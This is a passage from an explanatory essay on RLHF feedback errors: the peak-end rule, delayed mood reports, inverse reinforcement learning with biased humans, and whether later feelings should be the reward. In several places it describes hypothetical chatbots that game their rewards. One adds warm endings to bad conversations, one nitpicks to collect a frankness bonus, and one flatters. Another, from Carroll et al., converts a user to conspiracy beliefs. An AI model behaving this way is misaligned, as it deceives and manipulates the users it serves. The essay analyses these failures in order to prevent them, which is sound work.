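users for each kind, where σ is the standard deviation of mood between users. If σ is 2 and the answers differ by 1 point on the same day, 64 users per kind are enough. If the difference has shrunk to 0.1 points a month later, it takes 6,400. Small differences are realistic, since Luettgau and colleagues found none between advice and small talk after two to three weeks.

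The company could give some users a franker chatbot for the whole month, so that the effects of many answers add up. It would then learn which version to keep, but not which answers made that version better. Another problem is that reports on a laptop Ruth keeps for two years would probably arrive after the company had replaced the chatbot that recommended it.

### Errors of memory

A delayed report avoids forecasting errors, but it can contain memory errors unless users report how they feel now. For example, users have to rely on memory to answer "How have you felt since the conversation?"

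*From Experience to Memory* describes the best-known work on such memories, a 1993 experiment by Fredrickson and Kahneman. People watched short, plotless films, some pleasant and some unpleasant, and moved a slider to show how they felt from moment to moment. Afterwards they rated each film as a whole. The average of their feelings at the most extreme moment and in the final moments predicted these ratings best. Psychologists call this the peak-end rule, and use the term "duration neglect" for the related tendency to ignore how long an experience lasted. Both also appeared in the cold-water experiment, where most people chose to repeat the longer trial.

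The rule could make a company reward the wrong answer. Suppose Ruth feels bad for a day after frank criticism and then does well, while flattery leaves her at a middling level all week:

| Answer | Day 1 | Days 2 to 7 | Average of the week | Average of most extreme and last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 2 | 7 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| Flattering | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Her week goes better after the frank answer, but if her memory followed the peak-end rule exactly, she would give a higher rating to the week after the flattering answer.

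People's memories only partly follow the peak-end rule. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All’s well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end average and people's overall ratings. Duration had almost no effect. But the average of all the moments predicted the ratings about as well. The two averages rise and fall together in most experiences, so a correlation can't easily show which one people use.

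Experiments that change only the ending are better evidence. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) describes a trial in which doctors randomly assigned patients to a normal colonoscopy or a longer one. The longer one ended with a short period in which the instrument stayed still, which was uncomfortable but less painful. Patients who had the longer procedure remembered it as less unpleasant, and more of them returned for another colonoscopy.

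A chatbot rewarded for remembered feelings could learn a similar trick, such as adding a warm ending to a bad conversation. Armitage thinks prolonging the procedure could improve patients' health, because more of them would come back for screening. He still objects to doing it without telling them, since patients would probably consider the extra pain important to their decision. A chatbot's warm ending may not even have a health benefit to weigh against the deception.

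The rule seems weaker for ordinary days. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites a study of three national samples in which people's ratings of a whole day depended mostly on how they had felt on average, with each episode weighted by its length, and little on how the day ended. However, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, analysed 131,575 reports from 1,889 people in daily life and found that peaks and endings did have a disproportionate influence on later judgements of well-being. The size of the effect depended on whether the question was general or specific, so the wording of a follow-up question might reduce it.

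The length of the delay may matter too. *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* reports that people in the film experiment gave similar ratings after shorter and longer delays. But the study of clinic visits cites research in which the influence of peaks and endings faded somewhere between three and seven weeks, after which people relied more on what they knew about such events generally. If Ruth reports after two months on how criticism felt, she may therefore tell the company what she thinks criticism usually feels like, which is close to the belief behind her forecast.

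Present feelings also affect memories. *Time heals all wounds?* (Crawford and Marsh, 2023) cites a study in which people who saw themselves as stable over time remembered their earlier opinion of a relationship as closer to their current one than it had been. It also reviews evidence that the unpleasantness of remembering a bad event fades faster than the pleasure of remembering a good one, sometimes within 12 hours. A user who looks back on bad advice may therefore judge it too mildly. Asking users at random times how they currently feel avoids most of these problems, but covering the whole period takes more users.

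### Correcting many ratings with a few reports

A company doesn't need a delayed report on every conversation. It could collect immediate ratings from everyone and delayed reports from a few hundred users, then use the second group to learn how the two are related. Suppose 400 users show the chatbot a job application. Half receive a flattering answer and half a frank one, at random. They rate the answer at once and report their mood later in the month, both from 0 to 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each kind of answer gets only two different ratings, equally often:

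| Answer | Immediate rating | Average later feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 6 | 5.0 |
| Flattering | 8 | 6.0 |
| Frank | 4 | 5.5 |
| Frank | 6 | 6.5 |

Within each kind, a rating 2 points higher goes with a later feeling 1 point higher. Among answers rated 6, the frank ones lead to a later feeling 1.5 points higher. These invented averages therefore fit the formula

later feeling = 2 + 0.5 · rating + 1.5 · frank

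where "frank" is 1 for a frank answer and 0 for a flattering one.

Suppose a user rates two new answers, giving a flattering one 8 and a frank one 6. The formula predicts a later feeling of 2 + 4 = 6 for the flattering answer and 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 for the frank one. If engineers use these predictions instead of the immediate ratings as rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of preferring the flattering answer falls from 88 to 38 percent. They could apply the same correction to a million immediate ratings without contacting anyone else.

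The correction must include the type of answer. If the company predicted later feeling from the rating alone, a higher rating would always predict a higher later feeling, so the correction would never change which of two answers ranks higher.

The sample also has to be large enough. If later feelings vary with a standard deviation of 2 around the formula, 200 users per kind of answer give a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9 points for the frank answer's advantage. With 20 users per kind, the interval would be about −0.7 to 1.7, and the company couldn't tell which answer was better. The company also needs to assign the answers at random. If confident people ask for frank criticism more often, the 1.5 points could reflect their confidence instead of the criticism.

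Even a good correction can fail once the company trains the chatbot on it. The correction adds 1.5 points to every answer that counts as frank, so the chatbot can gain them by listing trivial faults, such as a missing comma. Suppose users rate this nitpicking 6 at first, but later feel no better than after flattery with the same rating. The formula predicts that they will later report 6.5, but they report 5. The company couldn't have found this error in the original sample because the old chatbot hardly ever nitpicked. More reports about the old chatbot's answers wouldn't help, because they would only make the estimate of 1.5 more precise.

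The remedy is to keep collecting delayed reports on the latest version's answers and refit the formula. This limits how fast training can go. If the company follows up after a month, the correction is at least a month behind the chatbot, unless training pauses or the penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps new answers close to those in the sample. The formula can also hide differences between people. Frank answers might help most users but leave a few miserable for weeks, and the company would need many more reports to learn which users shouldn't get them.

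### Building the mistake into the mathematics

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have tried to correct for people's mistakes without follow-ups. They model the mistakes a person makes, then infer which preferences, combined with those mistakes, would best explain the person's choices.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for people who give in to temptation. In their model, a reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + k·d) of its full value, where k measures impatience. Suppose a walker with k = 1 values a vegetarian café at 10 and a doughnut shop at 6. At the start, the café is five steps away and worth 10/6 = 1.7 to her, and the shop is three steps away and worth 6/4 = 1.5, so she sets off for the café. Her route passes the shop, and when she gets there the doughnut is worth 6 and the café, still two steps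 away, is worth 10/3 = 3.3, so she buys the doughnut. She has mispredicted what she would want. A system that treats her choices as sensible apart from random slips would conclude that she prefers doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues gave their program descriptions of three walks by an imaginary person, who ended up at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. On the walk to the café, the person took a long detour around the doughnut shop, as someone avoiding temptation might. The program estimated a 0.59 probability that the person preferred the café. Of 50 human judges, 54 percent agreed, which isn't reliably more than half. The judges couldn't know the right answer, so their agreement shows only that the inference seems natural to people.

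This method needs a list of possible mistakes in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to learn the mistakes from data instead. Simulated walkers with various biases, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, crossed 8,000 small grids. In one version, the researchers gave the network the walkers' goals in 7,000 of the grids so that it could learn how they planned. It then had to infer their goals in the other 1,000.

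A system acting on these inferences earned 90 percent of the maximum reward on average. The same network earned 80 percent when trained to assume that walkers made only random mistakes, and 67 percent when trained to assume they made no mistakes.

But a network only approximates how someone plans. When the biased walkers made no random mistakes, an exact calculation that ignored their biases did better than the network that had learned them. For overconfident walkers, the calculation earned 98 percent and the network 82 percent. When those walkers also made random mistakes, the calculation earned only 9 percent and the network 79 percent. The advantage of learning a bias therefore depended heavily on whether the walkers made random mistakes as well. Shah and colleagues tested only simulated walkers, and a better network might lose less to approximation.

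Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) used a simpler method in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They kept the usual formula for noisy choice but estimated a separate reliability for each kind of feedback, such as comparing two routes or demonstrating one. To measure reliability, they gave people a known goal and counted how often their feedback fitted that goal.

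In simulations, using the fitted values helped with short-sighted people and with people who attended mainly to the most intense moments, a bias related to the peak-end rule. It didn't help with optimists, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Overestimating people's reliability did more harm than underestimating it. The fitted values also did better in a small study with seven real users.

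A single reliability value can't correct a mistake that all raters share. If most of them prefer flattery to criticism, any positive value in the Bradley-Terry formula still gives flattery the higher score. But a separate value for each source can help a company combine them, by giving delayed reports more weight than thumbs-up ratings where the two conflict.

Horter and colleagues went further and set the reliability separately for each comparison. A language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice, and the reliability becomes

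1 / (1 + e^(−k·(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which it falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. This can change the order. Suppose three raters prefer flattery and one prefers criticism. If the first three choices each get a reliability of 0.1 and the last gets 0.9, criticism ends up with the higher score, because 0.9 is more than 3 · 0.1.

The tests used puzzles and decision problems designed to expose biases, with simulated raters who gave three biased choices for every unbiased one. A chatbot trained with the method chose the right answer 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 42.4 percent before training and about 2 percent with fixed reliabilities. The method worked only where the language model could detect the bias. It raised accuracy by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases the model detected best and by at most 1 point for the four it detected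 worst.

Those problems had known right answers. To judge whether a rater has overestimated how much criticism hurts, the language model has to make its own prediction, which may contain the same error. Horter and colleagues also acknowledge that letting a model decide which stated preferences to discount risks paternalism.

### Why choices alone are not enough

A person's wishes cannot be recovered from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward (what the person wants) and a planner (which turns wants into actions). They prove that any reward fits any behaviour if the planner can be anything. Three explanations always work: the person wants nothing and acts out of habit, wants exactly what they do, or wants the opposite and always chooses the worst option.

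Preferring the simplest explanation makes the problem worse. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the wishes and the planner. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The three absurd explanations need hardly anything more, while a realistic account of someone's biases needs a longer program. This argument depends on which programming languages count as reasonable, so it is less conclusive than the first proof. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that engineers must add assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, which observation can't supply.

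More observation doesn't help with some ordinary mistakes either. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail. Suppose she sees every success correctly but mistakes half of the failures for successes. An option that works 40 percent of the time then seems to her to work 0.4 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 70 percent of the time. She behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option does work 70 percent of the time, so no amount of observation can distinguish the two.

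Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can identify one kind of bias by making a user's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a user with strong confirmation bias discounts the failures and keeps choosing it. The proof covers biases that grow with the user's confidence, but not a fixed tendency to misread results. Few companies could justify making their product fail on purpose, although the researchers also describe a gentler version that never overrides a user's choices.

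Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that the behaviour of people with the walker's kind of impatience generally doesn't reveal enough to work out what would be best for them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still finding out what suits them. If all we know is that their choices improve until they have little to regret, we can infer which option they like best, but not how they rank the rest or how much better the best one is. Ruth's chatbot needs to know how much better one option is than another to weigh the hurt of criticism against its benefit.

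Delayed reports supply the missing assumption that people can say fairly accurately how they feel now. With a few hundred such reports, engineers could estimate how far off forecasts are and correct the remaining ones. Shah and colleagues did much the same when they told their network what the walkers wanted in most of the grids. A mathematical model of forecasting errors therefore can't replace follow-ups, but it may reduce how many the company needs. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites earlier work in which a correct model of someone's irrationality made their wishes easier to infer.

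### Should later feelings be the goal?

Even perfect delayed reports might be the wrong thing to maximise, because people adapt to bad conditions. Dialysis patients rate their lives much higher than healthy people expect, so a chatbot rewarded for later feelings would get less reward for preventing kidney failure than most people think it deserves. The smaller reward could be correct if most people are wrong about dialysis. But in the larger experiment by Damschroder and colleagues, thinking about adaptation had no detectable effect on how many years of life people would give up to avoid paraplegia. They may value being able to walk for reasons other than their mood.

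People also pursue goals that they don't expect to make them happy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it brings him no happiness. A chatbot that maximised his later mood would talk him out of that ambition.

A company can answer this objection by using delayed reports only to measure feelings, without making feelings the whole reward. In the earlier example of Ruth's job application, the rater expected criticism to hurt by 6, but it hurt by 2. Delayed reports could correct the 6 to a 2, and a separate measure, such as whether she got an interview, could cover the benefit of 4. Ruth would still have to decide how much hurt an interview is worth.

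A chatbot that changes what people feel instead of serving them is harder to deal with. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows him some anyway, he rates the first at −100 but becomes a believer and rates each later one at +100. Over three steps the system gets a total reward of −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so it learns to convert him, even though he accurately reports how he feels each time.

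They compare eight ways to decide whose judgement should count when a person changes, and find problems with all of them. The table lists four of the eight, and the first three correspond roughly to ways of collecting feedback:

| Whose judgement counts | Similar feedback | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The person at the start | A forecast made before the conversation | Holds people to wishes they might outgrow |
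| The person at each moment | Reports of current feelings | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | A delayed report on the whole period | Ignores any earlier objections |
| Every version of the person | None in common use | Often allows the system to do nothing |

A forecast therefore has one advantage over a delayed report, because Ruth makes it before the chatbot has had a chance to change her. A thumbs-up at the end of a conversation mostly lacks this advantage, and Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to letting the person as they are at the end decide.

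Choosing a different waiting time doesn't solve the problem. Waiting longer can reward the chatbot for slower kinds of influence, such as gradually lowering someone's expectations, while asking sooner misses harm that takes time to appear. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts users at once but later loses the company their trust. Delayed reports would catch clickbait, but they could still reward a chatbot for converting Bob.

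The last row of the table is their own proposal, which permits influence only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system at all. This would rule out converting Bob, since he objects beforehand. It would also rule out persuading someone to give up a harmful belief if they would object at first but be grateful afterwards.

A company could apply a looser form of this rule by asking users what they want before they receive advice and how they feel later, then rewarding only answers that do well on both. Suppose Ruth says she wants to leave her job, and the chatbot soothes her until she is content to stay. A rule based only on her later report would reward the chatbot, but the combined rule would not. However, the combined rule would also not reward the chatbot if it had helped her see good reasons to change her mind.
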